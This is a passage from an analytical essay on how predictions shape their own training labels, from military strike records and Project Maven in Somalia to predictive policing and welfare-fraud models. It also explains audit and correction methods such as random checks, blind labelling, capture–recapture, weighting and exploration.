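*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a CNA report, draws on several thousand incidents from various operations. A collection of this size helps show how harm happens, but it contains only incidents that somebody noticed, so it cannot show how many went unnoticed. The report points out that a precision-guided bomb does not protect civilians whom an army has mistaken for a target. It also suggests that AI could help prevent such mistakes by warning operators that they are now following a different vehicle from the one they first identified, or that new cars have appeared beside a building since the last estimate of civilian risk.

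### Corrections by official reviews

Official reviews do change labels, sometimes quickly. After airstrikes in the Afghan province of Farah in May 2009, a senior American general suggested that the Taliban had killed the families and displayed their bodies as victims of the bombing. Eleven days after the bombing, a Central Command team confirmed that the strikes had caused dozens of civilian casualties.

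Other corrections took years. A strike in Mosul in January 2017 killed 16 civilians in three homes. The military rejected the allegation because 1 minute and 22 seconds of footage showed no dead or injured civilians. It acknowledged the deaths only in September 2020, after repeated enquiries by The Times. If a military retrained a model every month on its current records, such an error would remain in the training data for more than 40 rounds. Even after the military acknowledged the error, somebody would still have to correct the data set.

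The drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 shows how one wrong label can produce another. American officials said they had destroyed a car full of explosives, but the strike had killed ten members of one family. The military apparently judged a man in the courtyard to be a combatant because he was with the driver, Zemari Ahmadi. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that the man was Ahmadi's cousin and had worked for the US military as a contractor. Journalists in Kabul quickly contradicted the official account. The Intercept (2021) reported that an investigation by the Air Force's inspector general found no violations of the law, but that finding concerns the conduct of those involved and does not make the original label correct.

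More recently, in a report required by Congress, the Pentagon accepted that two American strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes this as one of the largest tolls the United States has officially recognised in recent history. Airwars had already documented the bombing campaign strike by strike. Reviews like these can establish what happened in a particular case, but they provide little information about strikes that nobody reported. An error rate based on them would suffer from selective labels, because outside attention influences which cases the military examines.

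### Somalia after the introduction of Maven

The American military introduced Project Maven's image-recognition software in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an investigation for The Intercept and Airwars, compares civilian harm before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

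| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for roughly two thirds of the rise. The proportion of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about 14 to just over 20 per cent. With so few strikes, the margin of error on that difference is about 11 percentage points either way, so it could easily be due to chance.

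Maven may have affected the number of strikes, since the project aimed to find more targets and speed up attacks. But American policy had already changed before Maven, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" in March 2017. Reported strikes then increased dramatically, according to Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia*. Before the designation, strikes had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. It also made more use of private contractors.

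These changes took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes both strict and looser rules. AFRICOM, the US command for Africa, counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). The air campaign was already growing when Maven arrived, whatever the software contributed.

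The counts also have weaknesses. Airwars combines military statements with news reports, social media posts and documents obtained by journalists (The Intercept, 2020). In *Appendix A* (2023), a data set drawn from Airwars' records, AFRICOM had claimed 245 of 329 likely American strikes, so the evidence for about a quarter came from other sources. If journalists paid more attention to Somalia as the bombing intensified, they would have recorded a larger share of the deaths. AFRICOM said that al-Shabaab, the Islamist group it was fighting, had used old or doctored footage and forced residents to make false claims.

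AFRICOM's own figures are no more reliable as a baseline. In 2019, it said that 110 strikes had killed 800 "terrorists" and no civilians, a claim that an Amnesty official called "just not plausible" in an interview with The Intercept (2019). That April, after an internal review, it acknowledged at least two civilian casualties from a strike a year earlier and blamed a reporting error that it believed was isolated, according to PRI (2019). The command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, so anyone repeating the comparison for later strikes will have to rely on outside counts. Those strikes include at least 104 in 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

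The largest gap in the evidence is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. A fair test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same area and under the same rules. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the data support that. The data also do not show that Maven increased harm, although the article's headline may lead readers to think it did.

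Palantir, which joined the project after Google left in 2018, replied that Maven's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians in war. But Manson's book reports that in unfamiliar terrain the first models identified objects correctly less than 30 per cent of the time, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Those figures don't measure whether Maven could distinguish fighters from civilians. They also may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there, according to *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the investigation (Shabibi, 2026).

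### The vehicle at Barisha

That difference mattered in Syria in October 2019, during the American raid on ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound. Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, Shabibi reports, and the ground commander called in an attack. One of the men in the vehicle, Barakat, later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm.

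The military rejected Barakat's claim. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. The detection was correct in that there was a vehicle, but treating its occupants as a threat was a separate judgement. Shabibi's account does not establish how much the software influenced that judgement.

If the men were farm workers, as Barakat says, the official record still lists no civilian casualties that would contradict that judgement. A developer who used the record to check Maven's performance could reasonably count the vehicle as a success. No public evidence indicates that anyone used the record this way. The public learned of the software's part in the attack only from Manson's book, almost seven years later.

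## Tests that reveal self-confirming labels

Developers usually test a model on held-out records, which they set aside before training. The test works if those records are a fair sample of the cases the model will be used on. It fails for self-confirming labels because the held-out records came from the same patrols, searches or strikes as the training data.

In the example of districts A and B, a model that always places the next incident in A correctly predicts 11 of the first 21 records, or 52 per cent. After a year of patrols that follow the ranking, it correctly predicts 191 of 201, or 95 per cent, although the districts still have the same amount of crime. A department that tracked held-out accuracy would conclude that its model had improved. If the department tested only on the year's new records, which all come from A, the model would score 100 per cent.

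*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* describes label biases as "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data". A gap between two groups in a dataset may come from biased labels or from a real difference, and the data looks the same either way. An auditor therefore needs information that the model's actions did not shape.

### Random checks below the threshold

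Random checks are the strongest source of such information. The auditor lists everyone the system could have flagged, draws names at random from those it did not flag, and has investigators check them as thoroughly as they would a flagged case. A reference sample is a set of cases chosen by a known random rule and checked independently of the model. The method requires a complete list and investigators who can recognise a real case.

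If an auditor checks 300 of 10,000 unflagged people and finds no real cases, there may still be some among the rest. If a share p of the 10,000 are real cases, the chance of finding none in 300 checks is about (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5 per cent when p is 0.99 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is about 1 per cent, or about 100 missed cases. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives nearly the same bound.

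| Random checks, all without a hit | Upper bound on the miss rate | Misses still possible among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | about 490 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |

A hundred misses can be a large share of the real cases. If the system flagged 100 people and 60 of them were real cases, it may have found every real case, or only 60 of 160. A single hit among the 300 checks raises the upper bound to about 1.6 per cent, or 160 misses. If investigators recognise only half of the real cases they check, the upper bound is about 200 misses even when the sample has no hits.

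These checks look for cases the system missed. To find people it wrongly confirmed, the auditor needs a second random sample, this time of flagged cases, relabeled using a source that did not rely on the flag.

Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* analyses 6,129 investigations by Sweden's social insurance agency in 2017 into parents who had claimed an allowance for staying home with sick children. A model had chosen 5,082 of the cases, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes on their applications than men, but the model selected women more than 1.5 times as often.

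The model's own cases would not have shown this. Its hit rate was only 1.08 times as high for men as for women, so its selections produced about 1.4 times as many recorded mistakes per female applicant as per male applicant. A model retrained on those records alone would learn to predict more mistakes by women. The agency refused to say whether it trained its models on random samples, so it is unclear whether this happened.

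Random selection does not correct a bad definition. In another random sample, which the agency used to estimate fraud, case workers found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2 per cent of applications. The agency counted two or more such days as fraud, without establishing intent. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as fraud, but Lighthouse Reports calculated that a four-day rule would reduce the share to just over 6 per cent.

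The agency replied that a human investigator always makes the final decision. It later suspended the model after the country's data protection authority intervened in 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses random checks to test a live model that looks for fraud in requests for advance benefit payments. Staff receive a mix of high-risk requests and a random control group, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025. In 2024/25, the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection.

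The department does not publish the two rates, and the same ratio could come from rates of 3 per cent and 1 per cent or 60 per cent and 20 per cent. The department's head, Peter Schofield, wrote in a letter to MPs that staff had rejected around 7,000 of the requests flagged over three years (quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). Staff would have reviewed about 233,000 flagged requests if the hit rate was 3 per cent, but fewer than 12,000 if it was 60 per cent.

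The control group also does not seem to have produced a precise estimate of total fraud. The official estimate of fraud and error for 2024/25 ranges from £0 to £60 million. Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers, quotes Schofield as writing that "we do not have a formal random enquiry programme in place".

### Randomised predictions

A reference sample can show that the records are unrepresentative, but not whether the predictions made them so. To test that, an organisation has to vary the predictions. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a procedure called OP-AB for doing this. It assigns predictions at random in a set number of cases, then checks whether the outcomes differ using a chi-squared or Fisher's exact test, both standard ways of comparing proportions.

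A police department could, for example, take 400 people near its cut-off and mark a random half of them as high risk. If officers later recorded offences by 60 of the 200 marked people and 40 of the others, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2 per cent of the time. The marks would probably have influenced the records, but the test would not show whether officers had watched the marked people more closely or the marks had changed people's behaviour. The result would also be misleading if officers neglected the unmarked people to watch the marked ones.

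The paper includes a version of its test for repeated monitoring, since a model's influence can change. Frequent testing needs a stricter standard of proof. If a department's predictions had no effect, testing every month at the usual 5 per cent level would still give it a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Deliberately giving someone a false high score can cause harm. Withholding the prediction is milder, and it happened by accident with the undelivered PredPol boxes that Jabri studied. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that influence outcomes, covers both these hold-out groups and drift detection, which looks for changes in the data over time. Drift is weaker evidence of a feedback loop than a hold-out comparison, because a change of season can also cause drift and a loop that has stabilized no longer produces any.

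### Blind labelling

Predictions can also influence the person who assigns the label. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments in which participants judged legal cases from testimonies, with support from an AI. When the AI was wrong, participants who judged before seeing its assessment were more accurate than those who judged afterwards. When the AI was right, judging afterwards appeared to help in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant in the second, which had a larger and more varied sample.

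Model outputs can sway professionals too. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a study in which judges read descriptions of invented defendants, some with a risk score and some without. The score lowered the probability of prison for affluent defendants from 59.5 to 44.4 per cent and raised it for relatively poor ones from 45.8 to 61.2 per cent. The paper also cites a study in which a model for classifying liver cancer made pathologists more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

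In blind labelling, the person who decides the outcome does not know the prediction. DWP does this by hiding the risk score from its reviewers and not telling them that the model made the referral. An organisation can also test old labels by drawing a random sample of past cases, removing the prediction and the original label, and giving the files to new reviewers.

Blind review cannot correct a file that the system has already shaped. In the earlier example of two shopkeepers under unequal surveillance, a blind reviewer would still find six suspicious calls in one man's file and perhaps none in the other's.

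### Comparison with an independent survey

A survey can measure what official records leave out, as the drug-use survey did in the Oakland study. In *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) combined the US victimisation survey with police records of violent crime from 2006 to 2015. They used 11,145 surveyed incidents, each with a single offender, to estimate how likely a victim was to inform the police, based on details such as the type of crime, the injury and the people involved. They then applied those probabilities to the police records, so that if half of all robberies of a certain kind reach the police, each recorded one counts as two.

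In one study, about one in two violent offences became known to the police and about one in five led to an arrest. An arrest rate calculated from police records alone would therefore be roughly 40 per cent instead of 20.

The calculation assumes that police record every crime they hear about, and that a crime with given characteristics is as likely to be reported in the police data as in the survey. Researchers cannot check the second assumption case by case because they cannot link the two sets of records. The method also suits only some offences. Fogliato and colleagues left out property crime because its victims often don't see the offender.

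An independent benchmark can reveal a bias that a comparison based on official records hides. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) calculated four risk scores for people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. Among people with similar arrest records, the scores were 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher for Black people than for white people. They then used national surveys to estimate how many offences had not led to arrest. When they matched people on their estimated offences instead, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 points.

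Their starting formula estimates offences by dividing arrests by the arrest rate. If two groups each have 20 arrests, but police make an arrest for 20 per cent of offences in the first group and 10 per cent in the second, the first group committed 100 offences and the second 200. Treating their members as equally risky is unfair to the first group, and a test that compares people with the same number of arrests cannot detect this unfairness.

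The missing offences in this study are simulated, and national arrest rates may not apply to one Texas county, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Surveys also miss some offences, because some people refuse to take part or conceal what they have done. Researchers cannot separate inherited bias from feedback with a single survey. They would need surveys from before and after a system's introduction to see whether the gap between crime and recorded crime widened where the model sent police.

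### Differences between decision-makers

When no one will authorise random checks, differences between decision-makers can partly replace them. If a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, a lenient judge's releases provide outcomes for defendants whom a strict judge would have detained. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this in a method called contraction, which compares a model with human judges at the same release rate.

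In an invented example, two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants:

1. The lenient judge releases 900, and 180 of them fail to return to court.
2. The strict judge releases 700, and 105 fail to return.
3. The model ranks the lenient judge's 900 releases by risk, and the auditor removes the 200 riskiest.
4. If 100 of those 200 had failed to return, 80 failures remain among the other 700.

At a release rate of 70 per cent, the model would have had 80 failures, compared with 105 for the strict judge. Kleinberg and colleagues relied partly on such differences between judges in their bail study. An auditor would look for contaminated labels by training a model on the strict judge's releases and testing it on the kinds of defendant whom only the lenient judge released.

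The method works only if cases are assigned to judges at random. The model also benefits from the lenient judge's decisions, because the 100 defendants whom that judge jailed stay in jail throughout the comparison. Some defendants have no chance of release under any judge, so comparing judges cannot show what they would have done if released. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where someone arrested for murder may be ineligible for release.

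Chen, Li and Mao (2023, *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*) extend the idea from evaluating a finished model to training a new one. They treat the choice of decision-maker as an instrumental variable, which affects whether a label exists but does not directly affect the outcome.

A deliberate trial is more reliable than accidental differences. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which humans receive an algorithm's advice for a random half of their decisions. Even with outcomes missing, the trial can measure exactly how much the advice changes the accuracy of those decisions. For an algorithm that decides alone, it can give only a range for accuracy. If loan officers refused 80 of 1,000 applicants whom the algorithm would have accepted, anywhere from 0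 to 80 of those refused might have defaulted. Combining the two halves of the trial narrows the range more than relying on the most lenient decision-maker does.

The trial assumes that an outcome depends only on the decision, not on how someone reached it. This is reasonable for a loan, because a borrower's ability to repay is unlikely to depend on who recommended approval. It is doubtful in policing, where an officer may search a flagged person more thoroughly than an unflagged one. The assumption therefore rules out one of the ways labels become self-confirming.

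### Hit rates and thresholds

Hit-rate tests are easier to run because they use only the cases that someone checked. Researchers developed them to look for discrimination in police searches. If officers find weapons on 30 per cent of the people they search in one group and 50 per cent in another, they may be searching the first group on weaker suspicion. In a feedback loop, the lower hit rate could mean that the model is sending officers to people whose risk its old records overstate.

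Unequal hit rates can also arise from an equal standard. Officers might search everyone with at least a 20 per cent chance of carrying a weapon. If half of those searched in one group have a 20 per cent chance and half have an 80 per cent chance, the hit rate is 50 per cent. If the chances in another group are split evenly between 20 and 40 per cent, the hit rate is 30 per cent. Threshold tests address this problem by estimating the minimum level of suspicion at which officers search members of each group. The estimates depend on an assumption about how risk varies within each group, and a wrong assumption can create a false difference between the thresholds or hide a real one.

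DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), a fairness assessment of a benefits model, compares how often the model flagged each group with how often staff confirmed the fraud. People under 35 were flagged more often than those aged 35 to 44, and their flags were more often correct. Some other age groups were also flagged more often, but their flags were less often correct. The model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although the two groups had equivalent confirmation rates. DWP decided to retrain the model to reduce these inconsistencies.

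DWP treats higher flag rates as a good sign when hit rates are higher too. But a flag counts as correct when a member of staff refuses the payment, so the test cannot find errors that staff share with the model. Blind review makes such errors less likely but does not remove them. The test also has another weakness. In the Swedish data, hit rates for men and women were almost equal even though the model selected women much more often, and only the random sample showed that women did not make more mistakes.

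### Discovered and reported incidents

A police department can look for feedback by separating the incidents its officers discover from those the public reports. If crime is rising in a patrolled district, both counts should normally rise. If only the discovered incidents increase, the patrols are a likely cause.

| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| District A, reported | 100 | 102 |
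| District A, discovered | 20 | 40 |
| District B, reported | 100 | 101 |
| District B, discovered | 20 | 10 |

Total records rise by 18 per cent in A and fall by 8 per cent in B, while residents' reports barely change in either. This suggests that officers moved from B to A while crime stayed where it was. The records and reports must cover the same types of offence, because a rise in drug dealing need not produce more reports of burglary.

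Jabri's study is a partial real example. Giving officers a predicted box reduced serious crime but appeared to increase traffic incidents, which officers mostly discover themselves.

Patrols can also make residents more willing to report crime, which is one possible reason calls about shots fired rose in the same study. If patrols increase both series, an auditor could mistake feedback for a real rise in crime.

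### Overlap between independent lists

Capture–recapture estimates how many events are missing from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count animals by marking one catch and seeing how many marked animals turn up in the next. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ events, and m events appear on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂/m

For example, suppose a military lists 40 strikes that harmed civilians, an outside organisation lists 60, and 20 are on both lists. The outside organisation found half of the military's cases, so it presumably found half of all cases, which makes the total 120. The lists cover 80 different strikes, so about 40 are on neither list. With so few events, the margin of error on the total is about 28 either way.

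The formula assumes that the lists are independent, that every event has a similar chance of appearing on a list, and that the auditor can match entries correctly. Independence is the hardest condition to meet in war. Many of the allegations that the US military found credible in Khan's records had come from outside investigators. If one list includes cases taken from the other, the overlap is too large. With 30 shared cases instead of 20, the estimated total in the example falls from 120 to 80, and the number that nobody recorded falls from 40 to 10.

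Lists that cover different places cause the opposite error, because they overlap too little and so make the estimate too high. If the lists don't overlap, the method gives no estimate. Khan and Gopal's list of civilian deaths, for instance, at first shared no cases with the coalition's.

Fogliato and colleagues describe their use of the victimisation survey as a special case of capture–recapture. Their method does not need to match individual crimes, but it assumes that the survey's reporting rates apply to the police data.

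### The records an audit needs

Most of these tests don't work if an organisation keeps only its final labels. An auditor also needs to know how each label was produced, including the inspection probability, the chance that a person or place would be checked under the policy in force.

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Everyone who was eligible, flagged or not | Draw a random sample and estimate misses |
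| The score, date and model version | Find labels that an earlier prediction may have influenced |
| The inspection probability | Separate random checks from chosen ones |
| The action taken, including hours of patrol or surveillance | Compare records per hour of observation |
| The source of the information | Separate discovered incidents from reported ones |
| Who assigned the label, and on what evidence | Compare reviewers and have someone else repeat the review |
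| Whether that person had seen the prediction | Estimate its influence on the label |

Organisations have to save this information when they act, because they often cannot reconstruct it later. The Pentagon cannot determine whether AI played a part in reported strikes in Iraq, so an auditor would be unable to choose which cases to examine.

Medical researchers have already agreed on part of a standard for documenting labels. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that documentation explain who decided which labels to include and how they generated them, and that it highlight labels with a high risk of bias, such as those that depend on someone's discretion. Under that recommendation, the label "combatant" would need a warning if an analyst had inferred it from a man's contacts.

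### Surveillance and strike data

An armed force could run some of these tests with its own records, but others depend on people or places that an auditor may be unable to reach.

| Test | Surveillance files | Strike records | Without independent access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | Possible for stored files | Possible for past strikes, with site visits | Shows only whether reviewers agree |
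| Withheld predictions and blind labels | Possible | Possible when assessing results | Still measures the prediction's influence |
| Independent survey | Unlikely to identify secret affiliations | Possible where researchers can visit | Fails |
| Differences between analysts | Possible if assignment is random | Weak, because true status is often unknown | Fails |
| Hit rates | Possible where later evidence exists | Misleading if the dead count as combatants by default | Fails |
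| Separate sources | Tips against the force's own surveillance | Outside allegations against internal reports | Works only if outside reports still arrive |
| List overlap | Few suitable lists | Possible for incidents of civilian harm | Fails |

Blind labelling is the most practical of these tests for a military because it doesn't require visiting strike sites or changing whom the force attacks. Suppose reviewers assess footage from 200 past strikes, and a random half of the files include the original nomination. If reviewers label 90 per cent of the dead as combatants when they see the nomination and 70 per cent when they don't, the nomination has probably raised the figure by about 20 points. The test does not show which figure is closer to the truth, because the nomination may contain sound intelligence that is missing from the footage.

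Outsiders can sometimes review a secret model, but secrecy limits what the public can learn from the review. Britain's Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the country, examined classified information about the DWP model. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model" and that the safeguards were effective, so the IMA took no further action. The IMA published no error rates. Leaving nationality out of a model also does not show that its labels are fair, since other information can stand in for nationality.

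Partial access can undermine even a random sample. If an auditor draws 300 strikes at random, reaches only 90 of the sites and finds no wrong labels, the upper bound on the error rate among reachable sites is about 3 per cent. But the other 210 labels could all be wrong, so the error rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 0 to 70 per cent. Replacing the unreachable sites with easier ones would bring the number of checks to 300 but leave out the places where the military's records are hardest to challenge.

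## Correcting the data by weighting and random exploration

If an audit shows that a police department's records overstate crime where officers patrol most, the department can drop or reweight some of the records before it next retrains its model, provided it knows how likely each patrol was. These adjustments cannot supply records from places where nobody went, so much of the research is on ways to send some patrols to places that the model ranks low.

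### Dropping discovered incidents

Ensign and colleagues repair their urn model by adding a second draw. When the officer discovers an incident, the department draws another ball and adds the new record only if the two balls have different colours. If 90 per cent of the balls belong to district A, the department drops 90 per cent of the incidents discovered in A and 10 per cent of those discovered in B.

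Let x be A's share of the balls. A gains a record on a given day if the officer goes to A, discovers an incident there, and the second ball belongs to B. The average gains are

A: x · λ_A · (1−x)  B: (1−x) · λ_B · x

Both gains contain the factor x(1−x), which cancels when one is divided by the other. New records therefore arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, whatever the patrol shares are. With discovery rates of 11 and 10 per cent, A's share of patrols settles at the correct 52.4 per cent instead of rising to 100.

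The repair works slowly when patrols are very unequal, because x(1−x) is then small. In Ensign and colleagues' most unequal pair of Oakland regions, the urn starts with 609 balls for one region and 7 for the other, although the first region's correct share is 61.0 per cent. If no records expire, the average-growth calculation suggests that the first region's share would take about three and a half years to fall from 98.9 to 80 per cent.

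When residents also report incidents, the department should filter only the discovered ones, since in this model the reports do not depend on where the officer went. Ensign and colleagues also increase the weight of reports from the district without a patrol, which seems unnecessary under their assumptions. If discovered incidents have weight w and reports have weight 1 − w, A gains (1 − w + w·x(1−x))·λ_A per day and B gains the same multiple of λ_B, so the ratio of their gains already equals the ratio of λ_A to λ_B.

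The two-ball rule does not work for three or more districts. If three districts have crime rates in the ratio 2:1:1, the first should get 50 per cent of patrols, but under this rule its share would settle at 60 per cent. To remove the effect of patrol probability on the data, the department has to keep each record with a probability inversely proportional to the chance that its district is patrolled. If the patrol shares are 80, 10 and 10 per cent, it would keep one in eight records from the first district and all the records from the others.

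### Weighting instead of dropping

Inverse-probability weighting uses the same principle but keeps every record. Horvitz and Thompson published the method in 1952 for surveys in which some people are more likely than others to be sampled. Each record counts as 1/p, where p is its inspection probability, and the estimated total is the sum of these weights. If a district has N incidents and officers see each with probability p, they record pN on average, so the weighted total averages N. Ensign and colleagues describe their repair as a rejection-sampling version of this estimator, which discards records at random instead of reweighting them.

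Suppose that officers patrol two equally dangerous districts on 90 and 10 of 100 days, and discover one incident per patrol day on average.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a patrol | 90 | 10 |
| Incidents recorded | 90 | 10 |
| Weight of each incident | 1.11 | 10 |
| Estimated incidents over 100 days | 100 | 100 |
| Standard error of the estimate | about 11 | about 32 |
| Records kept under the two-ball rule | 9 | 9 |

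The standard errors assume that incidents occur independently, so a count that averages 10 typically varies by √10, or about 3.2. Multiplying the count by its weight of 10 raises the standard error to about 32. The estimate for B is correct on average, but in any one period it could easily be 70 or 130. If officers had divided their time equally, both standard errors would be about 14.

Weighting makes better use of the data than dropping records. In this example, dropping discards 81 of A's 90 records, and the standard error of A's estimated share of crime is about 12 percentage points, compared with about 8 with weighting. But a department can drop records before the data enter the forecasting software, without changing the software.

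### The simulated repair of PredPol

Ensign and colleagues tested the filter on PredPol's algorithm, using two regions of Oakland at a time. On each simulated day, the algorithm trained on the previous 180 days of incidents and predicted a crime rate for each region. The department then chose a region at random in proportion to the two predictions. It kept the incidents discovered there with a probability equal to the other region's share of the predicted total.

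The researchers ran each one-year simulation 300 times. The region with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols when paired with the second-ranked region, and 61.0 per cent when paired with a randomly chosen one. With the repair, its share fluctuated around these values, though the researchers describe the process as "still quite noisy", whereas without the repair it varied widely between runs and did not settle at them. A real city gets only one run, so even with the repair its patrols could still be well off the correct share after a year.

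The unrepaired algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback when incidents reported by residents were added, while the repaired version again appeared to approach the correct shares. In these simulations, crime rates were constant and officers discovered incidents at the true rate. The results therefore show that the filter works with PredPol's more complicated formula when the filter's assumptions hold, but they do not test those assumptions.

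### What weighting cannot correct

The simulated department chose where to patrol by a random draw, so both regions always had some chance of a visit. The Los Angeles trials instead sent officers to the twenty highest-ranked squares. Given the day's forecast, those squares each had an inspection probability of 1 and all others had a probability of 0. Every patrol record would have a weight of 1, so weighting would leave the records unchanged.

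If a square has no chance of being inspected, officers discover no incidents there and there is nothing to weight. Its records would be empty whether it had no crime or a crime every hour. A very small chance of inspection is better in principle, but a department may wait a long time to benefit. If officers visit district B on one day in 100, they can expect to discover one incident, which gets a weight of 100. There is a 37 per cent chance that they discover none in that period, which would give an estimate of zero.

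Ensign and colleagues expect their approach to extend to cities with many regions, but they warn of technical difficulties with such small probabilities. If officers choose their own routes, an analyst can only estimate the probabilities, and any error in the estimates carries over into the weights.

Weighting also doesn't correct false labels. If two of the ten records from district B describe incidents that never happened, a weight of 10 turns them into 20 false incidents out of an estimated 100. In military data, a civilian whom an analyst wrongly recorded as a combatant would still be labeled a combatant, and if he came from a group that the military rarely inspected, his record would be counted many times over.

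The repair limits how far a steady supply of false records can distort patrols. In the earlier example of two equal districts, one invented incident per hundred days in A eventually sent every patrol there. With the repair, A would get 52.4 per cent of patrols, much closer to the correct 50 per cent. The repair also limits the effect of unequal scrutiny. If officers record twice as many incidents per patrol in A as in B for the same amount of crime, weighting gives A two thirds of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions may fail if recorded rates do not follow true crime rates.

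### Exploration with a fixed random share

Exploration gives low-ranked cases a chance of inspection. In the simplest version, a department follows its model for most patrols and assigns a fixed share at random. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that screen their own possible actions, states that if a share ε of choices comes from a random rule that picks case i with probability π₀(i), the case's inspection probability is at least ε·π₀(i). Auditing rejected cases at a fixed rate *a* keeps the probability at or above *a*, as long as the rate does not depend on the model's scores. Randomizing only among the top-ranked cases, as the Philadelphia software does, gives low-ranked cases no such guarantee.

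Reserving a fixed share of patrols for random locations can also leave each location with very few random visits. Suppose a city has 1,000 squares and 20 patrols a day, two of which go to random squares. Each square then has a 0.2 per cent chance of a random visit per day, and nearly half of them will have had none after a year. If patrols discover enough crime, the roughly 700 random patrols per year can show whether low-ranked squares as a group have more crime than the model predicts, but not which squares it underestimates. At the rate in the Pittsburgh trial, which produced four arrests in 20,000 patrols, 700 patrols would probably produce none.

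Computer scientists call the general problem apple tasting, because a sorter learns whether an apple is good only by biting into it. Except in some special cases, earlier algorithms for the problem made random choices. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that randomness is not essential. A deterministic method that sees the answer only after predicting "yes" can learn any class of rules that can be learned in the easiest standard setting, where the learner sees every correct answer. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that also chooses the order in which it examines the cases. The paper counts a problem as learnable if the number of mistakes grows more slowly than the number of cases.

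A deterministic method still requires inspecting some cases that look unpromising. It also produces no random sample, so an auditor may not be able to use its records to estimate how many cases the model misses.

### Bandit methods

A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs, in which the learner sees only the payoff of the option it chose. An upper-confidence-bound method ranks options by how good they could plausibly be, so it explores the ones with the least data. In the earlier example of a city with two areas, police never searched the south because the model's estimate of 40 per cent was below the cut-off of 45. If that estimate came from 25 searches, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 59 per cent. Police using the method would therefore keep searching the south, and would eventually find that the rate there was 50 per cent.

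Bandit methods explore less as they learn, so they divert fewer patrols, but most aim to maximise finds. With discovery rates of 11 and 10 per cent, a successful method would eventually send nearly every patrol to district A, just as the uncorrected urn model does. There would be good evidence that A had the higher rate, but the method would not meet Ensign and colleagues' goal of dividing patrols in proportion to crime. A department has to choose that goal separately.

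Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, require officers to be allocated fairly, meaning that a crime's chance of discovery differs by no more than a set amount between districts. In their main model, each officer discovers one crime if there is one left to find. So if five officers find three crimes in a district, the department knows there were exactly three, but if they find five, there may have been more.

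Their algorithm starts by dividing officers equally and then repeats these steps every day:

1. Estimate each district's average daily crime, allowing for days when there may have been more crimes than officers.
2. Calculate the allocation that would discover the most crime while meeting the fairness limit, if the estimates were correct.
3. If that allocation leaves any district without officers, repeat the previous day's allocation instead.

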